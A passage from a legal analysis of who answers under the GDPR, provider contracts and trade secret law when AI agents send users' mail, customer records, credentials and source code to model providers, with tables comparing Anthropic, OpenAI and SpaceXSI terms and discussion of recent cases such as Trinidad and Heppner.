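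The exemption probably covers the developer, because the CJEU looked in Ryneš at what the person was doing and who could see the result. She is only reading her mail, the agent sorts it for the same reason she would, and it goes to one company, not to the public. The court also remarked that correspondence and address books are personal activities even if they incidentally concern other people's private lives. A lawyer for one of her friends could still argue that giving years of messages to a company that may keep them isn't an ordinary part of correspondence, and that the exemption is too narrow to cover it.

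The exemption would cover fewer people than one might expect. A freelance designer whose mailbox holds messages from both friends and clients is not engaged in a *purely* personal activity when an agent reads all of it. An agent that can post could also take its user outside the exemption. If it put a club's membership list on a public web page, the facts would be much like those in *Lindqvist*.

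### What the provider owes the senders

Under Recital 18, the GDPR still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for private activities, so the user's exemption doesn't cover the provider. But the provider's obligations depend heavily on whether it is a controller or a processor, and the usual way of deciding this assumes a customer who is subject to the GDPR.

If the provider is only a processor, it must keep the messages secure, but its customer normally has the duties to inform people and to justify the processing. Here the customer is a private person without those duties, so nobody would have to tell the friends anything.

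If the provider is a controller, it needs its own legal basis. Under Article 14 it must also inform people whose data it got from someone else, unless that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. In that case it must take other steps, such as making the information public. A provider that knows the senders only as names in somebody's mailbox could probably rely on that exception. A friend who wanted to know what had happened to her message would then have to guess that an agent had read it and which company ran the model, then look up that company's privacy notice.

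A provider is at least a controller for what it does for its own purposes, such as training, which some consumer accounts allow. The developer can agree to training on her own words, but not on behalf of the other people in the 600 messages. A friend's message that he has broken his foot and is off work is health data, as in Lindqvist, so the provider would need one of the narrow exceptions in Article 9 as well as an ordinary legal basis. Ireland's regulator has objected to this kind of training, but its statement doesn't settle the more common case, in which a provider answers the user, trains on nothing and keeps the messages for a month.

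The gap is widest when someone runs an open-source agent on a home computer and pays for the model through a business-style API account. The agent's makers may receive no data, the user is exempt, and the provider would normally be a processor. The senders would then have no controller to turn to, except for anything the provider does with the data for its own purposes. A court might well avoid this result by treating the provider as a controller, but that would depart from how regulators treat the same service when a firm buys it.

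The AEPD warns that an agent could also give consent or enter into a contract on its user's behalf, by mistake or because of an attack. Such consent is of doubtful validity even for the user, and it can't bind the people who wrote to her.

Nearly a quarter of people in the Netherlands paste someone else's message into an AI tool, according to a Dutch press release, Computable's *Bijna kwart Nederlanders plakt andermans appje in AI* (2026). Some 29% enter sensitive data of their own, and they are hardly more careful with other people's. People who paste a message at least choose which one to share, whereas an agent with access to the mailbox can send messages that its user would never have pasted.

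### What regulators have said about private agents

The AEPD's guide does not cover domestic use, and says only that it may also raise compliance issues. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), has come closer to addressing it. On 12 February 2026 it warned against OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that carries out tasks on its user's computer, and against similar systems. According to PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open-source AI agents as a Trojan horse for hackers* (2026), the AP explained that users give such an agent full access to their computer, including email, files and online services. The AP saw major risks of data breaches, account takeovers and outsiders gaining remote control.

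Hong Kong's privacy commissioner also issued a statement about OpenClaw and other agents, attributing the risks to their autonomy and high-level access to systems (summarised in Freshfields' *Agentic AI security risks*). These warnings are mainly about security. They can help someone decide whether to install an agent, but a friend whose messages the agent has already sent to a model provider would not learn from them whom to complain to.

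The AP did raise other people's data in an earlier warning. In February 2025 it told users of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek that entering information about other people could break privacy law (Dutch News, *Dutch privacy watchdog warns about uploading info to DeepSeek*, 2025). This is hard to reconcile with the household exemption if the user is a private person asking for advice about a friend, but it makes more sense if the user is at work. The AP's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, gave DeepSeek's own handling of personal information as the reason for the warning, so the one breaking the law could also be DeepSeek.

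### Terms that make the user responsible

A provider might try to close the gap with a clause that makes users responsible for whatever they enter. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) set up a taskforce so that national authorities investigating ChatGPT could cooperate, and the taskforce considered such a clause in its *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024). It took the view that responsibility for ensuring compliance with the GDPR "should not be transferred to data subjects" in this way, according to Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB*.

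The taskforce based this on fairness, one of the GDPR's general principles. William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, a law firm's commentary, also reads the report as accepting that OpenAI processes data in ChatGPT in order to train the model, and not to provide accurate information. If that is right, OpenAI is pursuing a purpose of its own, and a controller can't sign away its duties to the public in a contract with one user. So if the developer clicked "I agree" to a term saying that she had every right to share her mailbox, the provider would still owe her friends whatever it owed them before. (She might have broken her contract with the provider, which is a separate matter.)

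The argument seems at least as strong for an agent as for a chatbot. ChatGPT's users in 2024 mostly typed or pasted their inputs and could have left a name out, whereas the developer asked one question about her mail and the software collected the rest of the input.

However, the taskforce's views carry less weight than formal guidance. They were preliminary, and the EDPB said they did not prejudge what each authority would decide in its own investigation. They also concern clauses aimed at individuals, so a firm that is itself a controller can't use them to pass its duties to the provider.

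No later EDPB position seems to have replaced this one. The EDPB's December 2024 opinion on AI models covers personal data in developing and deploying models, including when a model counts as anonymous. According to an undated update to BABL AI's *EDPB Taskforce Report Highlights GDPR Compliance Issues for ChatGPT*, no new binding guidance has superseded the taskforce's conclusions.

### A work task on a personal subscription

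The next morning the developer uses the same personal subscription to repair the payment test, perhaps because she prefers it to the firm's account or because the firm has none. The household exemption no longer applies because the task is professional, even though she pays for the subscription herself.

The firm is still the controller of the 500 records, since the developer is working on its behalf, but it has no relationship with the provider. The provider's promises about retention and training are made to her. The firm has no data processing agreement, can't see or delete the conversation, and loses any way to reach it if she leaves. It has therefore broken the GDPR, either by using a processor without the contract that Article 28 requires or by disclosing the records to another controller without an obvious legal basis.

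The developer chose who received the data for the firm's purpose and got nothing from the customers' data herself. This weighs against treating her as a controller, although one could argue that she became one because choosing the recipient is one of the essential means. She would be a controller for any use of the data for her own purposes, such as asking the agent to pick likely buyers for her own start-up out of the export or to find a former partner's address, even with the same file on the same account.

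Regulators have fined employees on this basis. In 2019 the data protection authority of Baden-Württemberg, in Germany, fined a police officer €1,400 for using a number plate and official databases to get the phone number of someone he had met. He had acted for private reasons, so the authority did not attribute the offence to the police.

The employer may still be accountable when this happens. In *Misbruik van persoonsgegevens door gemeenteambtenaren* (2026), a study of municipal officials who misused personal data, the AP treated the misuse as a cause of data breaches that municipalities have to prevent, detect and deal with. An official can thus be a controller for what she does with a resident's file, while her municipality is accountable for the poor security that let her open it.

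### The chatbot leaks

In August 2024 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) announced in *Caution* (2024) that it had recently received several reports of breaches in which employees had shared personal data, for example of patients or customers, with a chatbot. According to Computable, one employee of a doctor's practice had entered patients' medical data into a chatbot against the practice's rules. Another case came from a telecoms company. Employees often used the tools on their own initiative, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA warns employers of AI data breaches*.

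In a larger case, described by Lintermans in *Privacy and LLMs*, the city of Eindhoven found through an internal analysis that staff had uploaded many files with personal data of residents and employees to public AI websites, and it reported the leak to the AP on 23 October 2025. *AI in the Workplace*, by the employment lawyer Westhoeve (2026), attributes the uploads to ignorance and convenience and describes their scope and impact as unclear. The GDPR requires the controller to report a breach, so by reporting this one Eindhoven treated itself as the controller of files that its staff had sent to companies of their own choosing.

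In all of these cases a person, not an agent, disclosed the information by putting a file or a copied passage into a chat window. The cases therefore support the claim that an employer is accountable for staff who use unapproved AI services, but they can't settle who is accountable when the software picks the file. They also don't show how often such leaks happen. Organisations reported 39,407 breaches to the AP in 2025, according to the AP's *AI vergroot risico's rond phishing en datalekken* (2026), and nearly two-thirds involved letters. The AP has no separate category for chatbot uploads. If they were filed under "other", they were among 4,074 reports, about 10% of the total. Many more uploads could have gone unreported because nobody noticed them.

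The harm can extend beyond data protection. A Dutch examining magistrate held that entering privileged legal information into ChatGPT can count as disclosing it, and so end its confidentiality, because the service stores what users enter and may use it for training (CMS's *One prompt can cost you privilege*). That reasoning applies more strongly to a consumer subscription than to a business account with zero retention, so an employee's choice of account could affect whether a court still treats a client's secrets as confidential.

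### What an unenforced ban is worth

An employer is the controller of its customers' records even if it had forbidden employees to upload them through personal accounts, which is most firms' natural defence. A ban does affect whether the upload is a personal data breach. Under the GDPR, an unauthorised disclosure of personal data is a breach, and an upload that the employer had prohibited is plainly unauthorised. If the employer had allowed personal accounts, the upload might not be a breach in that sense, but the employer would have chosen to send customers' records to a company with which it had no contract.

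Juris, a German legal database company, sent advertising to a lawyer who had objected to it, and blamed an employee for not following its instructions. In Case C-741/21 (2024), the CJEU held that a controller can't escape liability merely by pointing to an employee's failure, because it has to make sure that its staff apply its instructions correctly. An employer that bans personal AI accounts but never checks whether staff comply is relying on the same kind of instruction.

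An unenforced ban may count against the employer. Under the Lithuanian judgment on the COVID-19 app, an authority can fine a controller that could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the rules. NL Times' *Over half of municipal workers are using AI* (2025), published four days before Eindhoven reported its leak, found that 55% of Dutch municipal employees used AI tools at work, without formal guidelines or support. About 90% of municipalities worried that this would lead to data breaches or poor data security. An employer that has put this worry in writing and done nothing about it will struggle to argue that it was unaware.

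A ban that the employer enforces counts for more, since the GDPR requires suitable security measures, not perfect ones. Under the AP's advice on USB sticks, which is a good model, an organisation that forbids them must make staff aware of the risks and provide safe alternatives. For AI tools, Westhoeve recommends a policy that lists the permitted tools and their permitted uses, the internal alternatives, whom employees should ask when unsure, and the penalties, up to dismissal in severe cases. According to Lintermans, Eindhoven's staff may use only Microsoft's Copilot, inside the city's own environment.

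A firm's policy on agents has to cover which account the agent runs under and which folders it can open. A policy about what staff may upload would miss the main risk, because the developer in the payment test uploads nothing herself. The firm can enforce the limit on folders by keeping customer exports off developers' laptops.

Westhoeve also warns that employees who fear a sanction for every mistake may hide their errors. A firm can look up sessions under its own business account, but if a developer used a personal subscription on her own laptop, the firm will probably learn of a leak only if she reports it.

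## What do the providers' contracts make the customer answer for?

A firm that moves its developers from personal subscriptions to a business account gains a contract with the model provider, but it also accepts responsibility for almost everything its agents send. Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), which now sells xAI's models to businesses, all make the customer answer for the text that reaches the model, even if no person selected it, and limit what they would pay if they lost that text. These clauses divide costs between the firm and the provider. They don't change who is a controller under the GDPR, and they don't bind the 500 customers in the payment test, who never agreed to them.

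### Which documents apply

Which contract applies depends on the account. Anthropic's terms for individuals cover Claude Code on a Free, Pro or Max plan, while its *Commercial Terms of Service* cover Claude Code when it runs on an API key.

A business contract usually consists of a main agreement, a data processing agreement (which providers call an addendum), a usage policy and extra terms for particular features. In both OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) and Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, the extra terms prevail over the main agreement if the two conflict.

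Extra terms also change often. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, OpenAI revised its service terms in June, twice in September and again in October 2026, and the current text dates from 13 November. OpenAI's main agreement has been more stable. A new version replaced the May 2025 text on 1 January 2026, but the clauses ConductAtlas quotes from it match the old wording. The data processing agreement that OpenAI (2025) published in December also took effect on 1 January.

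Anthropic's business terms are undated, but ConductAtlas gave their effective date as 17 June 2025 when it copied them in May 2026. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for businesses date from 27 October, and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) from 8 October 2025.

| | Anthropic, business | OpenAI, business | SpaceXSI, business | Anthropic, consumers outside Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
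| Who answers for inputs | Customer | Customer | Customer, "solely" | User |
| Who answers for the agent's actions | Customer, for all activity under its account | Customer, for all activity under its account | Customer, for everything its users do | User, for all "Actions" |
| Data the customer may not send | Anything it has no right to send | The same, and US health records without an extra agreement | Personal data outside the zero-retention API; US health records without an extra agreement | Anything the user has no right to send |
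| Provider's stated role | Left to the data processing agreement | Processor | Processor | Left to the privacy policy |
| Provider's notice of a leak | Left to the data processing agreement | Without undue delay, for personal data | Promptly, for any confidential information | No clause |
| Claims the customer must cover | Those related to its inputs | Those related to its content | Those alleging that its inputs broke privacy or other law | Those related to any use of the service |
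| Cap on the provider's liability | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, but no cap for breach of confidentiality | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Changes | Take effect 30 days after posting | OpenAI revises the service terms itself | Both sides must sign, except for the use policy and data processing agreement | Continued use counts as acceptance |

### Inputs and actions

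Anthropic's business terms define inputs as what the customer or its users submit. The firm's lawyer could argue that nobody at the firm submitted the .env file in the payment test, because the model requested it and Anthropic's software sent it.

The argument is a fair reading of that definition, but it probably fails because the customer is also responsible for "all activity under its account", with no exception for unintended activity. The argument is even weaker under SpaceXSI's definition of input, which covers anything the customer's users process through the service, including through another company's integration.

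OpenAI has the same rule on account activity and kept it in the terms it adapted for US government buyers (OpenAI, 2026). The government did get the right to a refund if OpenAI discontinues a service already paid for. If a buyer of that size accepted the rule, a small firm is unlikely to negotiate it away.

Consumers accept a more explicit duty. Anthropic's consumer terms define "Actions" as things the service does on the user's behalf, such as manipulating software or processing data. The user is responsible for all of them and acknowledges that they may not operate as she intended. So the developer who gives an agent access to her own mailbox has agreed to answer for steps she never wanted. xAI's consumers accepted a similar duty for their content under a February 2025 version of its *Terms of Service*, which has since been replaced.

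OpenAI added a clause on 30 September 2026 that covers its personal agents, called Dots, and "related agentic features". It makes users responsible for the actions these agents take and "content they share on your behalf". Users must also supervise the agents as closely as suits the task and its possible consequences, which includes setting limits and reviewing what the agents do.

It is unclear whether Codex is a related agentic feature. OpenAI's separate section on Codex deals only with the licences that may apply to the code it writes. If the clause covers Codex, the developer in the payment test would have trouble complying, because she could review the command that prints .env before it runs but not the output before it goes to OpenAI. The only effective supervision would be a limit that she or the firm set beforehand, such as keeping the agent out of the folder that contains .env.

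### Data the firm may not send

None of the three main agreements explicitly prohibits submitting credentials. Their rules on passwords and keys protect access to the provider's own service, for example by forbidding employees to share a login. But the firm promises the provider that it has all the rights and permissions it needs to submit its inputs. If the firm's contract with the payment company requires it to keep the payment key secret, the firm broke its promise to the provider when the agent sent the key in request 4.

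Under OpenAI's data processing agreement, the customer similarly guarantees that it has given all the notices and holds all the consents that the law requires for personal data. A firm whose privacy notice never mentions an AI provider may have broken this guarantee before any incident. The agreement also describes sensitive data as not intended for transfer "unless the user includes it unexpectedly in unstructured data". This roughly describes what an agent does in a mailbox, except that the agent includes the data, not the user.

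SpaceXSI has the strictest rule. The customer promises not to submit personal data intentionally, and to make reasonable efforts to stop its users from submitting any, except through the zero-retention API. The firm in the payment test did not intend to send 500 records, but leaving the export where an agent could open it was hardly a reasonable effort to prevent this. Another clause makes the customer "solely responsible" for keeping all personal data inside the zero-retention API, and it doesn't mention intention.

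A firm could break this rule before its agent opens a file, if the agent software sends SpaceXSI's ordinary API a folder path that contains the developer's name, as Codex's first request can. A firm that wants to comply should therefore use the zero-retention API for all its agents' work.

The rules on reporting leaks also treat the two kinds of secret differently. OpenAI's duty to report a breach covers only personal data. A thief who copied request 4 or 5 from the payment test would have the payment key and the database password but none of the customer records, which enter the conversation at request 6. OpenAI could argue that its data processing agreement didn't require it to tell the firm, unless something else in the request, such as the developer's name, counted as personal data. SpaceXSI has to report the loss of any confidential information, which includes everything the customer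 submits. That promise is more useful when a key is stolen, because the firm can replace the key within minutes of hearing about it.

### What a stolen payment key would be worth

Suppose the firm pays its provider $2,000 a month, or $24,000 a year. Somebody steals the payment test's requests from the provider and uses the key to take $180,000 out of the firm's account at the payment company. The firm also spends $40,000 on investigators and repairs and loses $100,000 in sales while its payments are down, for a total loss of $320,000.

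Two kinds of clause limit how much of this the firm could get back. One excludes indirect losses, such as lost sales, and the other caps the total. The three providers combine them differently.

| Contract | Losses the firm can claim | Cap | Most the firm could recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Direct only: $220,000 | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| OpenAI | All: $320,000 | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| SpaceXSI | Direct only: $220,000 | None | $220,000 |

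The figures are for a case where the provider broke its duty of confidentiality without gross negligence and an arbitrator or judge treats the stolen money as a direct loss, which the provider would surely dispute. For breaches of security or confidentiality, OpenAI lifts its exclusion of indirect losses but keeps its cap on liability. SpaceXSI lifts the cap for breaches of confidentiality but keeps the exclusion. Anthropic lifts neither.

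SpaceXSI's version is clearly the best for this firm. OpenAI's concession on indirect losses doesn't help the firm, because the direct losses alone are nine times the cap. The firm would have to spend about $26,700 a month, more than thirteen times what it pays now, for the cap to cover the whole loss. The cap depends on how much the firm uses the model, regardless of how dangerous its secrets are.

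A firm may recover nothing from the provider for losses caused by a preview feature. OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services, and SpaceXSI disclaims it as far as the law allows. Many new agent functions first appear as previews, so a firm should check whether its developers are using one before it relies on any liability cap.

On a personal subscription, the sums are tiny. At $20 a month, six months' fees come to $120, slightly more than the $100 minimum. Anthropic's consumer terms outside Europe also exclude all damages, including direct ones, so the $120 matters only if a court refuses to apply that exclusion. The firm, not the developer, lost the money, and it isn't a party to the contract.

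All these figures also depend on the firm proving where the thief got the key. It usually can't, because the key exists in many copies. Zero retention makes this harder, and SpaceXSI warns that it can't produce deleted content even for a court. The provider owes nothing without proof of a breach, and receiving the .env file wasn't a breach, because the firm's agent sent it.

### Indemnities

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, usually by defending them against a lawsuit and paying what the court awards. Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXSI each indemnify customers against claims that the provider's services infringe intellectual property rights, but not against privacy claims. Customers must indemnify the provider against claims about the data they submitted, and the cap on liability does not apply to indemnities.

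Suppose 50 of the 500 customers sued Anthropic because it had received their records, and a court awarded them $1,000 each. The firm would owe Anthropic $50,000 plus Anthropic's defence costs. If Anthropic lost the payment key, it would owe the firm at most $24,000.

Anthropic's indemnity excuses the firm from paying to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of law or breach of the agreement. If the 50 customers sued because poor security at Anthropic had let a thief in, Anthropic would probably have to bear the cost itself. OpenAI's May 2025 wording and SpaceXSI's current terms have no such exception, although a court might be reluctant to make a firm pay for the provider's own negligence.

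### Where a promise stops

The clauses so far cover firms that buy directly from the provider, but firms that use an independent maker's agent often buy from that maker instead. For example, Cognition's *Enterprise Terms of Service* (2026), dated 15 January, are between the customer and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin.

Suppose the firm buys its agent from a maker of this kind, the maker buys access to models from a reseller, and the reseller buys it from a model provider. Each sale has its own contract, and the firm is a party only to the first.

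A company that builds a product on SpaceXSI's models must bind its users to terms that protect SpaceXSI at least as well as the company's own contract with SpaceXSI does. But those users get no contract with SpaceXSI, and the company's contract gives almost nobody else any rights. The firm in the payment test could therefore have to follow SpaceXSI's rules on acceptable use without being able to enforce SpaceXSI's promise of confidentiality.

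The maker may advertise zero retention and switch it on in its account with the reseller, but the reseller may still forward the request to a host that stores it, as Dragos found some hosts doing. The host may have broken a promise to the reseller, and the reseller a promise to the maker, but the firm can complain only to the maker. If the maker's contract commits it only to requesting zero retention, nobody has broken a promise to the firm.

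Compensation has the same problem. The provider's liability cap might be several million dollars because the reseller spends that much, but the firm can claim only under its contract with the maker, up to whatever cap that contract sets. The reseller holds the contract with the provider, but it has lost nothing, so it has little reason to sue.

OpenAI tells its own customer, which here would be the reseller, about a breach. The firm finds out only after the reseller tells the maker and the maker tells the firm. OpenAI also tells its customers about new subcontractors and gives them 30 days to object. A firm two contracts away may hear of the change after the 30 days are over.

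Some of these reseller chains may be unauthorised. Anthropic forbids reselling its services without its express approval, and OpenAI's May 2025 agreement forbids customers from reselling or leasing access to their accounts. A firm that buys through a reseller should ask to see the approval, since the provider can cut off a reseller that lacks it. Approval gives less assurance about data retention, because an approved reseller can still forward requests to other hosts.

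### Plug-ins and tool servers

An agent can also send the secret to a service that the model provider doesn't run. All three providers disclaim responsibility for these services. Anthropic treats optional third-party features as outside its services. SpaceXSI accepts no liability for a loss caused by a third-party service, even if its own service made the connection possible.

OpenAI's clause on apps, its name for connections between ChatGPT and outside services, goes further. A user who enables an app authorises and instructs OpenAI to send relevant parts of the conversation to that app, and OpenAI is not responsible for the data afterwards. The word "instruct" probably matters, because the GDPR allows a processor to act only on its customer's documented instructions. Under OpenAI's data processing agreement, settings that the customer chooses in OpenAI's tools count as such instructions.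 So when an administrator enables an app, OpenAI has a documented instruction for every later transfer, including those the model starts on its own.

A firm that connects its own MCP server takes on more duties. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025), dated 17 December, apply to these custom connections, and OpenAI makes the firm responsible for ensuring that the connection and the application behind it comply. In the payment test, a developer who links the firm's customer database to ChatGPT makes the firm both the user and the developer of an app, so if the app leaks data, OpenAI can cite the firm's duties in either role.

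### What the law does not let these contracts do

Article 28 of the GDPR sets minimum terms for any contract between a controller and a processor. The provider must follow the controller's instructions, keep the data secure, help the controller meet its own duties, and delete or return the data when the service ends. The provider also has its own duty to secure personal data, whatever the contract says. SpaceXSI disclaims all responsibility if a customer that has chosen zero retention lets personal data through the ordinary API. That disclaimer may be effective between the two companies, but it wouldn't stop a European regulator from fining SpaceXSI for leaving those records unprotected.

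It is less clear whether Article 28 allows the liability cap. Under that article, a processor that hires another processor remains "fully liable" to the controller if the second one fails. OpenAI accepts liability for its subcontractors, subject to the cap in the main agreement. "Fully" could mean that OpenAI must answer for a subcontractor's failure exactly as for its own, in which case a cap on both is allowed. It could also mean that OpenAI must cover the whole loss, in which case a firm owed $220,000 could not be limited to $24,000. The first reading fits common commercial practice better, and a firm would be unwise to count on the second.

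Changes to the terms are more open to challenge. The EDPB's guidelines on controllers and processors require a processor to notify the controller directly of changes to the data processing terms and get its approval, and they treat publication on a website as insufficient. Anthropic's business terms let it make changes that take effect 30 days after it posts them. Anthropic also offers to email customers about updates, including updates to its data processing agreement, but an email provides only notice, not approval. It is doubtful that a firm in Europe approves a change by saying nothing for 30 days. The question has already come up, since Anthropic's June 2026 retention rule overrode existing zero-retention arrangements for its newest models.

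Article 28 protects only personal data. For the payment key and the database password, the firm can rely on little more than the contract's confidentiality clause, and the liability cap limits any damages.

The 1993 directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts also protects EU consumers. Under it, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at her expense. Anthropic's terms for users outside Europe make a private person cover all of a trillion-dollar company's losses related to her use of the service, and cap the company's own liability at $100 or six months' fees. Clauses like these could well fail the directive's test.

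The providers evidently know that the law differs. The version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for the European Economic Area and Switzerland keeps users responsible for all inputs and actions, but it preserves their legal right to a service of satisfactory quality and any liability that the law forbids Anthropic to exclude. OpenAI also has separate *Europe Terms of Use*. The directive protects only people acting outside their trade or profession, so it would not help the firm and might not help the developer with the payment test.

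In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A provider would be an obvious target if it promised consumers not to train on their data, then quietly changed its terms to allow training on data it already held. Anthropic's business terms rule out retroactive changes.

In 2025, Anthropic changed its consumer terms to let it train on chats and coding sessions unless the user opted out. It showed existing users a pop-up window about the change and gave them until 8 October to accept (Anthropic, 2025). For users who allowed training, it also extended data retention to five years.

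But the change applied to resumed sessions as well as new ones. If the developer had let an agent read .env in July 2025, allowed training in September, and then reopened the July session, the password she had sent under the old terms would have come under the new ones.

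## Which law protects a password or a trade secret?

Data protection law covers only information about people. In the payment test it protects the 500 customers' records, but not the payment key or the firm's source code, which probably makes up most of what the agent sends. To protect those, the firm has to rely on its contracts, on criminal law against whoever uses the key, and on trade secret law, which protects valuable confidential information if its owner took reasonable care to protect it. Recent American rulings suggest that a firm could lose trade secret protection for code it sends from a consumer account, but would probably keep it under a business contract.

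### Credentials that identify a person

The firm's developers all use the same key to its payment account, so the key doesn't identify anyone and isn't personal data. The database password isn't personal data either if it belongs to a shared login such as "app_server". An employee's own username and password would be personal data, because the username identifies her and the password opens her account.

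The tokens that many services issue to individual programmers are harder to classify. A token is a random string, but the service that issued it can look up its owner, and the firm often can too, while a model provider usually can't. Under the CJEU's reasoning about coded data in Case C-413/23 P, a token could be personal data for the firm but not for the provider.

A shared password can still matter under the GDPR if it gives access to personal data. A controller must secure its customers' records, including by protecting the password to the database that holds them. If the controller learned that its agent had sent this password to the provider and then left it unchanged for a year, a regulator could find that it had failed to secure the records. The GDPR does not cover a key to a server that holds no personal data.

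### The person who uses a stolen key

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also punishes unauthorised access, and a 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish it, at least in cases that aren't minor. A thief can't defend himself by arguing that the firm's own agent sent the key to the place he stole it from.

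These laws do little against the model provider. Receiving the .env file doesn't give the provider access to the firm's systems, so it commits no offence unless someone there tries to use the key. If it stores the key carelessly, it may still have broken its contract.

The American act also lets victims sue if their losses reach $5,000 in a year. Investigation and repair costs count, so the $40,000 the firm spent on these after the theft of its payment key would be enough. It is less clear whether the $180,000 the thief took from the firm's account counts as a loss. The firm would also have to find the thief, who may have worked from a rented server, as one of the attackers in the Dragos experiment did.

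The company that issued a key usually holds the key's owner responsible for its use. Anthropic, for example, makes business customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, which on its face includes a thief's. If the .env file had also contained an Anthropic key, the firm would probably owe Anthropic for every request the thief made with it.

### Can a password be a trade secret?

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) protects information if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. The EU's Directive 2016/943 has almost the same test. The information must be secret and have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

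A password is secret, and its owner normally tries to keep it that way, but it may lack the economic value that a trade secret must have. In *State Analysis v. American Financial Services Association* (2009), a federal court in Virginia held that database passwords were not trade secrets because they had no economic value independent of the information they opened. On that view, the law protects the contents of the database but not the password. A credential could qualify more easily under the EU directive. Its preamble treats information as commercially valuable if its theft would be likely to harm the holder's business or financial interests, as the theft of a payment key plainly would.

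The customer export could fall under both kinds of law. The records are the customers' personal data, and the list as a whole may be the firm's trade secret if the firm keeps it confidential. The firm could then sue a competitor that stole the list, and the customers would have their own claims against the firm.

Classifying the password matters less than it seems, since the firm can replace it in minutes. It can't replace its source code.

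### Source code in a consumer account

In *Trinidad v. OpenAI Inc* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed a claim by Rebecca Trinidad, who represented herself. She had developed what she called protocols and frameworks in conversations with ChatGPT, and alleged that OpenAI had taken them and sold them as its own features. The court held that the protocols and frameworks were not trade secrets because Trinidad had not alleged any reasonable measures to keep them secret and had disclosed them to OpenAI by using ChatGPT. It relied on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision under which an owner loses a trade secret by disclosing it to people who have no obligation to keep it confidential.

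Trinidad replied that OpenAI's terms made her the owner of ChatGPT's output, and that she had accepted those terms only because she had no real choice. The court said that owning an idea doesn't make it secret, and that she had consented to the disclosure whether or not the contract was enforceable against her.

This is a weak case to generalise from. The complaint was thin, and the court only had to decide whether it stated a claim. The company Trinidad sued was also the one she had told her secrets to. The court didn't consider whether a provider's privacy promises oblige it to keep a user's text confidential, which a user who had turned off training could argue. But the rule from *Ruckelshaus* is old and general, and would apply in the same way to a firm's source code.

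A business contract changes the result because it usually creates the missing obligation of confidentiality. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Secret Safe with AI* (2026) advises firms to look for terms that prohibit training on their data, restrict human review, impose confidentiality, and grant deletion and audit rights. Anthropic's and OpenAI's business terms require confidentiality and prohibit training without permission. Under some arrangements, staff at both companies can still read some flagged text. That is probably no worse for secrecy than storing code with an outside hosting company, as software firms routinely do.

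The law also doesn't require perfect secrecy. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025*, the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that what counts as reasonable protection depends on the nature of the secret and its context. It accepted contractual protections as sufficient at the pleading stage, before either side had produced evidence. In *Trade Secrets 2026*, Gershenson and Pope (2026) worry that owners will have to keep improving their protections as AI makes more information easy to find out, and will end up spending too much on them.

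The hardest case is when a developer breaks the firm's rules by using her own subscription to repair the payment test. A competitor that later obtained the code could cite *Trinidad* and argue that the firm had disclosed it to a company with no duty of confidence. The firm could answer that it hadn't consented, that one employee's lapse doesn't make its secrecy measures unreasonable, and that competitors still don't know the code. I expect the firm would have the better argument if it had enforced its rules and provided an approved agent, but would struggle if it had known for months that developers used personal accounts.

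Trinidad chose what to tell ChatGPT, but a firm using an agent may never have chosen to send a particular file. The DTSA partly covers such accidents. Someone who knows, or has reason to know, that he learned a trade secret by accident or mistake can be liable for using it. A provider that found a firm's confidential algorithm in its logs and built a product on it could be liable under that provision.

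None of this helps if the code becomes public. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) raises the concern that AI tools could make former trade secrets generally known or easy to find out. If a provider trained on the firm's code and the model reproduced it for anyone who asked, the firm might have a claim against the provider, but the code would no longer be a trade secret.

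### Heppner and legal privilege

More courts have considered what happens to legal confidentiality when someone uses a chatbot. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled on about 31 documents recording Bradley Heppner's exchanges with Claude. Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Claude to work out defence strategies after he knew he was a target of the investigation. His lawyers had not told him to. The FBI seized the documents when it arrested him, and he claimed two kinds of protection for them.

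Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to obtain or give legal advice. Rakoff rejected the claim because Claude is not a lawyer, because Heppner hadn't used it at his lawyers' direction, and because the exchanges were not confidential. He based the finding on confidentiality on Anthropic's consumer privacy policy, which allowed the company to train on users' text and disclose it to third parties, including regulators. He added that if Heppner had typed in anything his lawyers had told him, Heppner had waived the privilege in that information.

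The other protection, the work product doctrine, covers material prepared for litigation. Rakoff held that it didn't apply because Heppner had prepared the documents on his own initiative and they didn't reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time.

Four civil courts have gone the other way on work product:

- **Warner v. Gilbarco** (Michigan, 10 February 2026). The magistrate judge protected the AI materials of a plaintiff who represented herself, and called AI programs "tools, not persons", as quoted in Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes*.
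- **Morgan v. V2X** (Colorado, 30 March). Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, compared AI tools to Gmail, whose users don't give up all privacy because Google can technically read their mail.
- **Tate Group v. Legacy** (Texas, 3 June). The judge protected a party's ChatGPT conversations even though it had lawyers, and expressly rejected Heppner's reasoning, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026).
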